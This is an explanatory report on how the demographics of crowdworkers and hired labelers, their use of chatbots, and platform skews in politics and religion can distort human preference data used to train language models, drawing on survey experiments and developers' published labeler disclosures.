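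Workers began using language models for written tasks soon after ChatGPT appeared. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarize medical abstracts, at a dollar per summary. They trained a classifier on older human summaries and new ones from ChatGPT, then ran it on the workers' 46 summaries. It labeled 21 (46 percent) as machine-written at its normal setting and 15 (33 percent) at a stricter one. With so few summaries, the margins of error for the two estimates together span 20 to 61 percent.

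Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) used the same method in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* and estimated model use at 33 to 35 percent among 168 Prolific workers in July 2023. Two of the researchers worked for Prolific. In a second experiment with 720 workers, the estimate fell from 28 to 16 percent when the researchers told workers not to use AI and either disabled copying or showed the abstract as an image. Younger workers used models slightly more, by about 7 percentage points for a 40-year difference in age.

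Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, found that 34 percent of participants said they had used language models to help answer open-ended survey questions. According to Stanford's business school, the researchers asked about 800 people on Prolific and promised that admitting it would not affect their eligibility for later studies. The figure is the share of people who had ever done this, so the share of answers that came from a model could be much lower.

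Xu and Malkin, who collected their data in July and August 2025, flagged participants who admitted using a model, who copied survey text and pasted in outside text, or who pasted something into every open-ended answer. At least one of these criteria applied to 84 percent of participants on Mechanical Turk but only 8 percent (4 of 50) on Prolific. Nobody on Prolific admitted using a model, so self-reports can miss much of this use.

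Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seemed to reduce participants' use of language models, but at least 27 percent may still have used one. Another 29 percent gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers instead of workers. Of 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed some from language models. Almost two thirds of those 44 took unusually fast completion as a sign of language model use, but the suspected users in Xu and Malkin's study typically took longer than everyone else, about 10 minutes compared with 6. Researchers who rely on speed may therefore miss many workers who use language models.

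All of these studies concerned writing tasks, which are tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot. A preference comparison can take a single click, so using a chatbot saves a labeler no typing, though it could save them from reading two long responses. The studies don't show how often labelers let a model choose.

The closest evidence comes from answers to Xu and Malkin's multiple-choice questions. Participants suspected of using a language model answered six of nine opinion questions differently from the others. For example, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private places such as bedrooms. But 41 of the 46 suspected users were on Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the 153 other participants were on Prolific, so the differences could come from the platforms.

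Suspected chatbot users also did worse on a reading question: 67 percent answered correctly, compared with 91 percent of the others. All the chatbots the researchers tried got it right, so many of these workers had probably used a model for the writing and then carelessly clicked through the rest themselves. If labelers do the same, careless choices may be a bigger problem than machine-made ones.

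### When a model makes the choice

Using a model doesn't always replace the worker's judgment. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) distinguishes partial help, such as translation, from handing over a whole study. In preference labeling, a worker might ask a chatbot to explain a technical term and still make their own choice, but a worker who asks it which response is better passes on the chatbot's preference.

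A developer can't correct such choices by weighting the workers. In the earlier example, 70 percent of liberals and 40 percent of everyone else prefer the first of two responses, for a national figure of about 48 percent. If 40 percent of each group ask a chatbot that always picks the first response, the shares choosing it rise to 82 and 64 percent. Even a pool with no liberals would choose the first response 64 percent of the time, so no mix of the two groups can reproduce the national figure.

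The chatbot's choices may also be politically skewed. Pew Research Center reports that studies using AI to simulate survey respondents found that it represented Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understated disagreement. Chatbots could therefore add to the platforms' liberal skew, although simulating survey respondents is a different task from labeling preferences.

Ordinary quality checks might even favor labelers who use chatbots. In the 2023 Prolific study, the summaries classified as machine-written resembled one another more than the human ones did and kept more of the abstracts' key terms. If chatbots also make similar choices between responses, a developer who keeps the labelers who agree most with one another would tend to keep those using chatbots.

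### Identity checks and detection tools

Prolific has published the most detailed account of its defenses. Its *Methodological Justification Pack* explains that new participants must record a live video selfie, which the company's contractor matches to their ID. Prolific also requires occasional face scans to stop people from selling or sharing accounts. The scans happen outside studies, so they can't show who completes a study.

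Researchers can also add a tool that looks for copying, pasting and switching between browser tabs during written answers. Prolific reports that the tool catches 79 percent of AI-assisted responses, wrongly flags 0.6 percent of genuine ones, and is correct in 98.7 percent of its flags. The last figure depends on how common AI use was in the company's test. Prolific estimates from its audits that the rate of AI-assisted responding is below 1 percent. If 100 of 10,000 answers were AI-assisted, the tool would catch about 79 of them and wrongly flag about 59 genuine ones, so only 57 percent of its flags would be correct. The tool covers only written answers, so it cannot detect whether a labeler asked a chatbot which response to click.

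Outside tests suggest Prolific keeps out most fake participants. Prolific cites a 2026 study by Kay and Vlasceanu that flagged almost nobody on Prolific or Connect as a synthetic respondent, compared with about 9 percent on Qualtrics and 5 percent on Forthright. The study tested for answers that came entirely from a machine, so it doesn't contradict Xu and Malkin's finding that a few real people on Prolific used chatbots. Those results also date from before AI agents that can operate a web browser were widely available. Xu and Malkin found no participants using them, and in their trials the agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to take the survey.

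## Experiments repeated on platform workers and national samples

Researchers often defend platform samples by citing experiments that gave much the same result on Mechanical Turk as on a national sample. The evidence is good, but these experiments measure how much an argument or a change of wording shifts people's opinions. A preference comparison depends on the opinions people already hold, and platform workers' opinions can differ greatly from the public's even when both shift by the same amount.

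### Levels and effects

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly divide participants into groups, show each group a different version of a text or question, and then measure the same opinion in every group. A group's average answer is called a level, and the difference between two groups' averages is called a treatment effect. To test a platform, researchers run the same experiment on its workers and on a national sample, then compare the treatment effects.

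A skewed sample misestimates average opinion whenever the overrepresented people hold different opinions from everyone else, but it misestimates a treatment effect only if they respond differently to the treatment. Suppose an argument lowers support for a policy from 80 to 70 percent among liberals and from 40 to 30 percent among everyone else. In a worker pool that is half liberal, support falls from 60 to 50 percent. In a public that is a quarter liberal, it falls from 50 to 40 percent. The pool overstates support by 10 points but gives the correct effect, a 10-point drop. If the argument had moved only the liberals, the drop would have been 5 points in the pool and 2.5 in the public.

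Both errors have the same form:

error in level = Cov(*w*, *y*)

error in effect = Cov(*w*, *t*)

*w* is how overrepresented a person's type is in the sample (2 means twice its national share), *y* is the person's opinion, and *t* is how much the treatment changes it. Cov is the covariance, which is zero when two quantities are unrelated. If *t* is the same for everyone, the second error is zero, however skewed the sample. Generalizing from a convenience sample therefore depends critically on how much effects vary between people, as *The Generalizability of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimates Across Samples* (Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix, 2018) explains.

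### Twenty experiments on Mechanical Turk

Mullinix, Leeper and colleagues (2015), in *The Generalizability of Survey Experiments*, made one of the broadest comparisons of Mechanical Turk with a national sample. Their national results came from a program that runs academics' experiments on a randomly recruited online panel. In late 2012 they ran three new experiments on both samples at once. They then repeated 20 experiments that the program had already run, using more than 9,500 Mechanical Turk workers at about 40 cents per person per experiment. Each repeat cost about $500, compared with $15,000 for the original.

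The table gives the average answers in six of these experiments, first without the treatment and then with it. The first three use a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the strongest support.

| Experiment | National sample | Effect | Mechanical Turk | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument against forgiving student loans | 0.50 → 0.34 | −0.16 | 0.69 → 0.49 | −0.20 |
| Free-speech argument for allowing a hate rally | 0.44 → 0.59 | +0.15 | 0.52 → 0.68 | +0.17 |
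| Argument against the DREAM Act, an immigration bill | 0.67 → 0.50 | −0.17 | 0.66 → 0.58 | −0.08 |
| Disclosure of medical errors | 3.21 → 2.79 | −0.42 | 3.19 → 2.79 | −0.40 |
| Definition of political equality | 2.59 → 1.91 | −0.69 | 2.02 → 1.62 | −0.40 |
| Question about God's view of abortion | 3.57 → 4.24 | +0.67 | 2.64 → 2.80 | +0.16 |

(The paper's appendix seems to swap the two groups' labels for student loans and the DREAM Act, so those rows follow the direction described in its text.)

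The student loan experiment shows most clearly the difference between measuring support and measuring how an argument changes it. The argument against forgiveness lowered support by similar amounts in both samples, but workers who had read it still supported forgiveness about as much as members of the national sample who had not. Either sample could have been used to estimate the argument's effect, but a poll on Mechanical Turk would have badly overestimated national support.

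Mullinix and colleagues counted two results as matching if both samples showed a significant effect in the same direction or neither showed a significant effect. Fifteen of the 20 repeated experiments matched. Sixteen of the 20 had a second treatment group, and 14 of those comparisons also matched, for a total of 29 out of 36, or 81 percent. The samples never showed significant effects in opposite directions.

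This count can mislead because two similar effects count as a mismatch if one falls just short of significance, while two very different ones can count as a match. In an experiment about mortgage foreclosures, for example, the effect was 0.57 points nationally and 1.10 on Mechanical Turk. When the researchers compared effect sizes, they found a significant difference in 4 of the 36 comparisons. But some samples had only about 300 people, so these comparisons could have missed fairly large differences. The researchers also left out experiments designed for particular groups, such as Democrats or parents, and experiments whose results they expected to depend on timing, so the match rate might be lower for survey experiments in general.

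Weighting the workers to match the census on age, sex, race, education and region did not reliably help. It removed two of the seven mismatches but widened the gap in two other experiments. In one of those two, on measuring ideology, the effect was +0.21 in the national sample, while the workers' effect was +0.09 before weighting and −0.52 after. This may be because there were so few older workers.

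### Other samples and reluctant respondents

*Validating the demographic, political, psychological, and experimental results* (Coppock and McClellan, 2019) repeated five experiments on 3,504 people from Lucid. Four gave results similar to the originals. Not all of the originals used national samples, so matching them is limited evidence about the public. The original disease problem, for instance, was a classroom experiment with undergraduates.

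The fifth experiment tested corrections to a false rumor that President Obama's health care law would create "death panels" to decide who received care. The corrections had worked in 2010 but had little effect on Lucid in 2016, even though belief in the rumor started at nearly the same level (−0.19 and −0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1). The original participants were also online volunteers, so Coppock and McClellan thought it more likely that opinions about the law had hardened than that Lucid's members were unusual. Similar starting beliefs therefore don't guarantee similar treatment effects, or vice versa.

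Coppock and McClellan recommend Lucid for many experiments but advise against using any convenience sample to estimate what a population thinks. Pew Research Center's comparison of six samples supports that advice. On 28 benchmarks on topics such as voting and health, the opt-in samples were about half as accurate as the randomly recruited ones.

Even the national samples in these comparisons consist of people willing to take surveys, so results from a platform and a national panel could agree and both be wrong about everyone else. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, recruits its panel in a way that allows a partial test of this. It first sends ordinary invitations, which about 6 percent of people accept. It then offers a random subset of the others more money and usually sends someone to their door, and about 28 percent of that subset join.

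Across 50 experiments run on this panel between May 2017 and April 2020, the reluctant members responded to the treatments almost exactly as the eager ones did. A line fitted to the two groups' effects had a slope of 1.05, where 1 would mean equal effects on average. The groups differed significantly in four experiments, when chance alone would produce two or three. Nobody knows how people who still refused would have responded. But platform workers are very eager to take surveys, and the results make it less likely that such eagerness distorts most experiments.

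### The abortion experiment

The clearest counterexample involves religion, one of Mechanical Turk's largest skews. Participants give their own view of abortion on a scale from 1 (completely pro-choice) to 7 (completely pro-life) and say what they think God's view is, in random order. Answering about God first raised opposition to abortion by 0.67 points in the national sample used by Mullinix and colleagues, but by only 0.16 points among Mechanical Turk workers.

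Chandler and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mechanical Turk and Prime Panels. They report that being asked about God first raised opposition by 0.57 points among panel members who had passed the word test, but by only 0.06 points among workers. They had expected a difference because 20.4 percent of the workers were atheists, compared with 7.9 percent of these panel members.

The panel result is only marginally significant (*p* = .05), with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 1.14. That is surprisingly wide, given that the panel group was larger than the worker group, whose interval ran only from −0.34 to 0.46. Most likely, 0.57 is the difference between the two groups' effects, which would make the panel's own effect about 0.63, very close to the national figure.

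On either reading, the effect was larger in the panel than among the workers by half a point or slightly more. The gap between the national sample and the workers in the earlier study was also about half a point. Both gaps fell just short of clear significance, but chance is much less likely to produce the same gap twice in different groups of people than to produce it once.

The larger share of nonbelievers on Mechanical Turk probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Eighty percent of the panel members believed in God, compared with 58.5 percent of the workers. If the question about God affected only believers, and affected them equally on both platforms, the panel effect of 0.63 would imply an effect of about 0.46 on Mechanical Turk, at the very top of the workers' interval. Believers on Mechanical Turk may also have responded less because they were less devout, or chance may have exaggerated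 the gap.

For preference labeling, the average answers in this experiment matter more than the treatment effects. When people gave their own view first, workers averaged 2.64 and the national sample averaged 3.57. Demographic weighting raised the workers' average to 3.06, closing less than half the gap. A developer who weighted labelers the same way would still have had a group noticeably more pro-choice than the country.

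The political equality experiment is a less certain counterexample. Defining the term as every citizen's right to vote and participate in politics increased support for it by 0.69 points in the national sample and 0.40 points among workers. Workers already supported equality more strongly without the definition, so their support had less room to rise. But when Chandler and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found no significant difference between workers and panel members.

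### Differences between groups

A platform can reproduce an average effect and still misrepresent who responds to a treatment. *Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples*, by Stagnaro and colleagues, included two experiments, one of which asked some people about spending on "welfare" and others about spending on the poor. Americans are much more favorable to spending when it is described as for the poor. According to Fabio Giglietto's summary of the paper, this effect appeared in all nine samples, but differences by party, race and age appeared only in the more representative ones.

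The Republicans on the less representative platforms may have been too unusual to show the national pattern. According to the summary, some participants may also have misreported their identity, because familiar links between race, sex and politics were missing from the same samples. The racial result is less certain than the others. Coppock and McClellan found no statistically significant racial differences in the welfare experiment, either on Lucid or in the General Social Survey.

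The second experiment was the disease problem. Describing the outcomes as deaths instead of lives saved had a similar effect in every sample, and the effect did not differ between demographic groups. Together, the two experiments suggest that platform samples are more reliable for studying how people respond to risk than how they respond to politically loaded words.

A developer might compare liberal and conservative labelers to see whether they choose differently. If the platform's conservatives are unusual, the developer might find little difference and wrongly conclude that the political mix of labelers doesn't matter.

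Thompson and Pickett (2019), in *Are Relational Inferences from Crowdsourced and Opt-in Samples Generalizable?*, found a similar problem outside experiments. They used regression to measure how traits such as race and ideology predicted attitudes to criminal justice in five online samples, totaling more than 4,500 people, and compared the results with the General Social Survey. The relationships usually ran in the same direction, but 54 percent of the online estimates fell outside the national survey's 95 percent confidence intervals. Because the online estimates also have sampling error, about 17 percent of them would fall outside by chance if they were as precise as the survey's. The excess suggests that developers can't assume the gap between liberals and conservatives on a platform is as large as the gap nationally. The study also found that adjusting for demographics alone was not enough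 to fix the problem.

### What carries over to preference comparisons

Experiments repeated on platform workers and national samples have generally found similar treatment effects. The share of labelers who choose one response over another is a level, like the share of people who support a policy, so these results don't show that platform labelers choose as the public would.

A comparison resembles an experiment in that each labeler judges two responses to the same prompt, which removes some differences between people. A labeler who likes everything a chatbot writes and one who dislikes all of it can still agree about which response is better. But if one response favors forgiving student loans and the other opposes it, the labeler's politics affect the two judgments in opposite directions, and the comparison doesn't remove that influence.

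Comparisons are probably safe to use when people of all backgrounds apply the same standard, such as whether a spreadsheet formula works. Platform labelers should also be useful for measuring the average effect of a change in presentation. A developer could add bullet points to a randomly chosen half of the responses and see how much more often labelers choose them. The measured effect could be about right for the public even if the labelers' overall taste for bullet points differs from the public's, though heavy chatbot users might respond differently.

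A platform's skews are most likely to affect a comparison when the two responses differ on something that its overrepresented and underrepresented groups disagree about. Abortion and student debt are obvious examples, but the prompt itself need not be political or religious. If a user asks how to cope with a death in the family and only one response suggests prayer, a secular group of labelers may choose the other one more often than the public would.

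However, the subject of a prompt is only a rough guide. In the DREAM Act experiment, workers who had not read the argument supported the bill almost exactly as much as the national sample did, despite the platform's liberal lean. The national sample had only 133 people across both groups, so the close match could be partly luck.

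## What developers have reported about their preference labelers

Some developers have surveyed their own labelers and published the answers, which are more direct evidence of who labeled a particular dataset than surveys of platform workers. Most of these disclosures date from 2020 to 2022, and some cover only about 20 people. Like platform workers, the labelers were mostly young and highly educated, but the groups of labelers differed a lot in nationality and ethnicity. The early surveys left out religion and politics, though several newer datasets include one or the other.

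### OpenAI's contractors

OpenAI hired labelers for its 2020 summarization work through Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. It gave them paid training and kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with its researchers often enough. Twenty-one of them answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Of these, 62 percent were women and 85 percent had a degree. Two thirds were under 40, and nobody was 60 or older. Forty-five percent were American and 30 percent were Filipino.

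InstructGPT's labelers were even less American. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, and that 19 answered a survey. Fourteen of the 19 were under 35, and 17 had at least an undergraduate degree. The published nationality percentages are consistent with 18 answers, from four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. Surveys of American Mechanical Turk workers are therefore a very poor guide to this group's politics or religion.

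The paper describes the labelers as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia, which fits their reported ethnicities better than their nationalities. Ten people identified as Southeast Asian, but the published list of ethnic groups has no South Asian category, so the Bangladeshi labelers may have chosen the nearest one.

The nationality figures leave out more than half of the 40 contractors. Americans made up about 8 percent of the 40 if none of the missing people were American, and about 62 percent if all of them were. The true share is probably somewhere in between, but the survey data are too incomplete to narrow it down much.

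OpenAI chose these labelers by testing applicants, not by matching them to any population. Applicants ranked model responses and flagged sensitive text, including political text, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels, using a rough cutoff of 75 percent agreement. Applicants also wrote answers to sensitive prompts and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted a team that could recognize such speech for many groups, but said that it could not legally hire contractors by demographic traits.

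To check whether its results depended on these particular labelers, OpenAI hired others from the same suppliers without giving them the screening test. The new labelers also strongly preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of the older GPT-3. The researchers also divided the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labelers in the group left out 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for labelers in the training groups.

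This suggests swapping one contractor for another made little difference on average, but it is much weaker evidence about political prompts. Only about 7 percent of the reward model's training prompts contained sensitive content, about 8 percent asked for opinions and about 1 percent asked for a moral judgment. Liberal and conservative labelers could have disagreed sharply on these prompts with little effect on overall accuracy. The groups also had the same suppliers and instructions, so the test couldn't show how a different kind of labeler would have chosen.

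### Anthropic's Mechanical Turk workers

Anthropic relied much more on Mechanical Turk. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues invited American workers with the platform's "Masters" qualification to chat with Anthropic's models. At each turn, the worker saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful response.

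Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, which left more room for their own opinions to affect their choices than OpenAI's detailed instructions did. Workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63 percent of comparisons in a sample, while OpenAI's labelers agreed with its researchers on 77 percent in part of its summarization data. But the tasks were different, and open-ended conversations are probably harder to judge than summaries.

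Roughly 20 workers produced about 80 percent of Anthropic's early data. Anthropic read their conversations and kept the workers who wrote the most varied and sophisticated ones. It also vetted freelancers from Upwork. This produced a "select" group of about 30 people, half from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork, who regularly received high-priority tasks. A larger group of general Mechanical Turk workers mostly tried to provoke harmful responses.

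Anthropic surveyed both groups. Only three of the 28 select workers who answered were 45 or older, compared with 45 of the 115 general workers. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even though Anthropic judged workers on their writing and not their age. The select group also had a slightly higher share of graduates (71 percent against 64) and a lower share of White workers (68 percent against 82), but these differences could easily be due to chance in such a small group.

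*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) has a demographic table of the workers who tried to provoke harmful responses. Its counts for gender, age, ethnicity and education match those for the 115 general workers exactly, so both papers apparently used the same survey. The later paper also reports that the 115 came from a workforce of 324, of whom 307 worked through Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, so the table omits almost two thirds of the workforce.

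The researchers noted that White people were slightly overrepresented compared with the census and that the share of graduates was about twice the national share. They did not mention that only one of the 115 people was Hispanic, compared with nearly a fifth of the public. Surveys of Mechanical Turk as a whole also found few Hispanic people, but usually at least 5 percent.

### Google's safety raters

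Google took more care over ethnic balance for LaMDA, an early chatbot. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes 116 American workers, hired through an outside supplier, who rated whether the chatbot's responses were safe. They rated single responses rather than comparing them by preference, but Google used the ratings to train the model.

The company had sought a representative group of raters. Black raters made up 27 percent, about twice their national share, and Hispanic raters 15 percent, though raters could choose more than one ethnicity. Both groups are usually underrepresented on Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Age and education were still skewed, with 77 percent of raters holding a degree and only 4 percent aged 65 or over.

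The people who held the conversations were a different group, which included Google employees and volunteers as well as crowdworkers. Of these, 91 percent had a degree and 56 percent were between 25 and 34. Either of the two tables alone would give a misleading picture of the people who produced LaMDA's data.

Under Google's rules, the chatbot was supposed to avoid, among other things, content that someone could read as a position for or against a party or candidate. Democrats and Republicans might well disagree about which sentences fit that description. Google asked the raters about gender, sexual orientation, ethnicity and disability, but its table doesn't include party or religion.

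### Newer datasets

More recent research datasets describe far more people. Kirk and colleagues built PRISM in 2024 from the choices of 1,500 people recruited through Prolific, including a group of 473 in the United States and Britain balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. The dataset contains 27,172 comparisons, and its public files also give participants' religion.

Meta's Community Alignment dataset is larger still. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, hired through a data labeling platform that the paper does not name. The paper's appendix reports the annotators' political orientation. Meta also provides a subset for each country balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, with 2,215 people in all. The researchers avoid calling these subsets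 representative because they did not match them on education or region.

At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment, so researchers can compare how different groups choose when they see the same responses, instead of inferring it from surveys about other subjects. Anthropic's data does not allow this comparison because only one person judged each prompt and the surveys were anonymous. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged that they could not examine how workers' demographic traits affected their attacks on the model.

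Zhang and colleagues list 115 annotators for Anthropic's dataset. That number matches how many general workers answered the survey, but the full workforce was much larger. Mistakes like this are easy to make when developers publish a demographic table without clearly stating how many people it leaves out.

Other projects collected less information. *Aya Model* (2024), which presents a multilingual system, reports that the researchers did not formally ask evaluators for their demographic traits. The researchers describe the evaluators as diverse and believe that these traits did not affect the data, but nobody can test that belief without a record of the traits.

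*Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a test of AI safety and cultural appropriateness in several languages, relied mainly on two outside suppliers, which recorded different annotator traits in different regions. The Tamil-speaking annotators lived in the state of Tamil Nadu and had a median age of 36. All of them were Hindu, although the state also has millions of Christians and Muslims.

At least one large developer, Meta, still published labeler traits in 2025, for its Community Alignment dataset. But this is a public research dataset, so it does not show who labels data for Meta's commercial models. The 2022 disclosures also do not show who now labels data for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

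### The gap on religion and politics

The table compares these disclosures. The number of people includes only those who answered a survey or whom the developer otherwise described, so it is often smaller than the workforce.

| Data | People described | Main traits reported | Religion or politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarization, 2020 | 21 | Gender, ethnicity, nationality, age, education | Neither |
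| InstructGPT, 2022 | 19 of about 40 | Gender, ethnicity, nationality, age, education | Neither |
| Anthropic general workers, 2022 | 115 of 324 | Gender, sexual orientation, ethnicity, age, education, disability | Neither |
| Anthropic select workers, 2022 | 28 of about 30 | Same as above | Neither |
| LaMDA safety raters, 2022 | 116 | Gender, sexual orientation, ethnicity, age, education, disability | Neither |
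| *Aya Model*, 2024 | None | None formally | Neither |
| PRISM, 2024 | 1,500 | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion | Religion |
| Community Alignment, 2025 | 3,603 | Age, gender, ethnicity, political orientation | Politics |
| *Pluralis v0.1*, 2026 | Varies by region | Age, location, religion | Religion, for the Tamil group |

The early disclosures did not include labelers' religion or politics, and questions about them were rare in the work behind the first chatbots. Since 2024 the pattern has been more mixed, and such questions are no longer rare in public research data. *STAR* (2024), a study in which Americans tried to provoke bad behavior from language models and rated the results, includes a table of participants' religions.

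Legal limits on hiring don't explain the early omissions very well, because OpenAI surveyed people it had already hired and still asked about their ethnicity. Anthropic's use of census categories may explain them better, since the US census has no questions on religion or party. But Anthropic also asked about sexual orientation and disability, so it didn't simply copy the census form. Privacy could also be part of the reason. InstructGPT's table already shows that one respondent was Albanian and another Zimbabwean, and in a team of 40 who shared a chat room, colleagues could probably guess who they were.

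Perhaps the researchers did not expect party affiliation to matter for a general-purpose assistant. Researchers do ask about it when the task is openly political. In a 2025 study of crowd fact-checking, 46 percent of the 200 workers were Democrats and 28 percent were Republicans. That 18-point Democratic lead is somewhat smaller than the 24-point lead Chandler and colleagues found on Mechanical Turk, but much larger than the 4-point lead in their national benchmark.

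A single question about party would be of limited use for an international workforce. Of the 18 InstructGPT labelers who gave their nationality, seven were the only respondents from their countries, and only three could sensibly have called themselves Democrats or Republicans. A developer with such a team could instead ask about religion and specific issues, such as abortion or the role of government. If the developer linked these answers to each person's labels, using a code instead of a name, it could check whether the answers predicted labelers' choices.

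### From open crowds to hired specialists

Developers had begun moving away from open crowds well before Mechanical Turk closed. For WebGPT, a model that searched the web to answer questions, OpenAI first hired freelancers on Upwork and then used Surge AI, a data labeling company, to collect more data. According to *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), contractors first had to pass a paid trial of a few hours, during which the researchers checked their work by hand. The researchers doubted that they could break the job into much simpler tasks, the usual approach on Mechanical Turk.

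Pay also gives some idea of the change. In 2022, Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations designed to provoke the model. Workers could finish at least two sets an hour, so they earned at least $15 to $19 an hour, while Upwork freelancers received $20. For Community Alignment, Meta paid $28 to $90 an hour, depending on the annotator's country and education. Inflation and the different mix of countries explain some of the gap, but the top rate is clearly professional pay.

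The Communications Workers of America, a labor union, surveyed US data workers in 2025. It did not select respondents at random, so the survey can describe only their experiences. It can't establish what share of all labelers are specialists or how specialists' politics compare with the public's.

Hiring specialists probably increases the education skew, since a developer that wants lawyers or biologists has to recruit graduates. The same may be true of age, because people need time to qualify, although *Pluralis v0.1* also used eight graduate students and one researcher in South Korea. The political effect is harder to predict. American graduates lean liberal on average, but professions differ a great deal, so a developer hiring petroleum engineers would get a different political mix from one hiring novelists.

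Specialists might also have less opportunity to express their politics, since a chemist checking a calculation, for example, is mostly judging whether it is right. But if a developer has the same people compare conversations about family, religion or public policy, their expertise helps little and their opinions could matter as much as anyone else's.

### Why a platform's skew is not a dataset's skew

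Researchers who lack data on their own annotators sometimes cite figures for a whole platform instead. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) reports that its researchers did not collect annotators' traits. It instead quotes 2018 findings by Difallah and colleagues about Mechanical Turk, including that 75 percent of workers were in the United States and 16 percent in India. These figures were seven years old, and even current ones would have described everyone who could have taken the task rather than the people who did.

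Filters are one reason a developer's labelers can differ from a platform's workers as a whole. Anthropic experimented with Mechanical Turk's general and international workers, judged their work worse, and invited only Americans with the Masters qualification to its main task. That rule excluded workers in India, who may have made up a sixth of the platform's workers. The qualification probably changed the mix of Americans much less, since Walters and colleagues found that workers with and without it were nearly alike apart from their sex.

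Few of Anthropic's select workers were older people, which suggests that selecting workers by hand can have a larger effect. Choosing people for good writing probably brings in more graduates. OpenAI's test of agreement on sensitive text may also have favored some political views, but its survey had no question about politics, so nobody can tell whether it did.

Selected labelers do very different amounts of work. Five of WebGPT's 56 contractors provided about half of its data. In Anthropic's select group, Mechanical Turk workers were about half of the people but usually made 80 to 85 percent of each week's comparisons. On average, each made four to six times as many as an Upwork freelancer. Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to payment by the task, which rewarded speed.

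With workloads this uneven, a group can be a minority of the labelers and still make most of the comparisons. Suppose that 60 percent of the Mechanical Turk half and 30 percent of the Upwork half were liberal. Liberals would then be 45 percent of the labelers, but they would have made about 55 percent of the comparisons if everyone on the same platform did the same number.

Newer datasets seem to have avoided the worst of this problem. In Community Alignment, the median annotator made 67 comparisons and the average was about 65. In PRISM, the median was 19 and the average about 18. If a few people had done most of the work, the averages would be far above the medians. In these two datasets, a group's share of the annotators should therefore be a reasonable guide to its share of the comparisons.

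Preference data also can't capture what labelers prefer unless the responses differ in that respect. For example, if a user is grieving and all four responses are secular, a devout labeler has to choose a secular one. Zhang and colleagues studied this with everyday prompts and responses that emphasized either religion and tradition or reason and social change. Across 21 language models, a set of four ordinary responses included at least one that leaned traditional only 15 percent of the time on average.

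The researchers then tested how much a model could learn from such choices. They took the prompts from PRISM and had an AI judge, instead of people, choose the response closest to a given set of values. When the judge favored traditional values and the responses came from ordinary sampling, training barely made the models more traditional. Training worked much better when the researchers asked a single model to write four responses representing diverse values. Models fine-tuned on choices among those responses beat the originals about 70 to 90 percent of the time on the values the judge had favored.

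The judge was much more consistent than any real group of labelers, so their choices would presumably have had even less effect with the ordinary responses. A developer could recruit a perfectly balanced group and still learn little about religious users' preferences. Likewise, a very secular group would do little additional harm on prompts where every response was already secular.

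## Calculating how a skewed pool shifts preference data

A developer can calculate how far a skew shifts its preference data if it knows how the mix of labelers differs from the population and how differently the groups choose. Surveys provide the first, but data on the second is usually missing, so all the preference rates in this section's worked examples are assumptions meant only to show the arithmetic.

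### Two groups and one pair of responses

Take one prompt with two responses, A and B, and divide people into liberals and everyone else. Let *q* be the liberal share of the pool and *p* the liberal share of the population. Let *a* be the share of liberals who prefer A, and *b* the share of everyone else who do. The total share preferring A is:

in the pool: *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*

in the population: *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

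Subtracting the second line from the first gives the shift that the skew causes:

shift = (*q* − *p*) × (*a* − *b*)

The first factor is the skew and the second is the disagreement between the groups. If either is zero, the shift is zero, so a skew changes the data only where the groups disagree.

In the 2013 survey by Levay, Freese and Druckman, 58.4 percent of Mechanical Turk workers were liberal, compared with 27.8 percent of the national sample. If 70 percent of liberals and 40 percent of everyone else prefer response A to response B, both on the platform and in the country, then A gets a 57.5 percent majority among the workers but only 48.3 percent in the population. The shift of about 9.2 points is the difference in the share of liberals (0.306) multiplied by the difference between liberals and everyone else in the rate of preferring A (0.30).

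Now assume the groups differ by only 5 points, with 45 percent of liberals and 40 percent of everyone else preferring A. The skew is as large as before, but the shift is 0.306 × 0.05, or about 1.5 points. A gets 42.9 percent in the pool and 41.4 percent in the population, so majorities of both prefer B. A shift this small changes the winner only if the population is within 1.5 points of an even split.

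Some evidence suggests that raters' politics can have a modest effect on trained models. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) reports that models tuned on liberal feedback scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models tuned on conservative feedback, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. There was no detectable difference in toxicity. These scores measure a model's output, so a developer can't use them as preference rates in the formula.

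### From shares to reward scores

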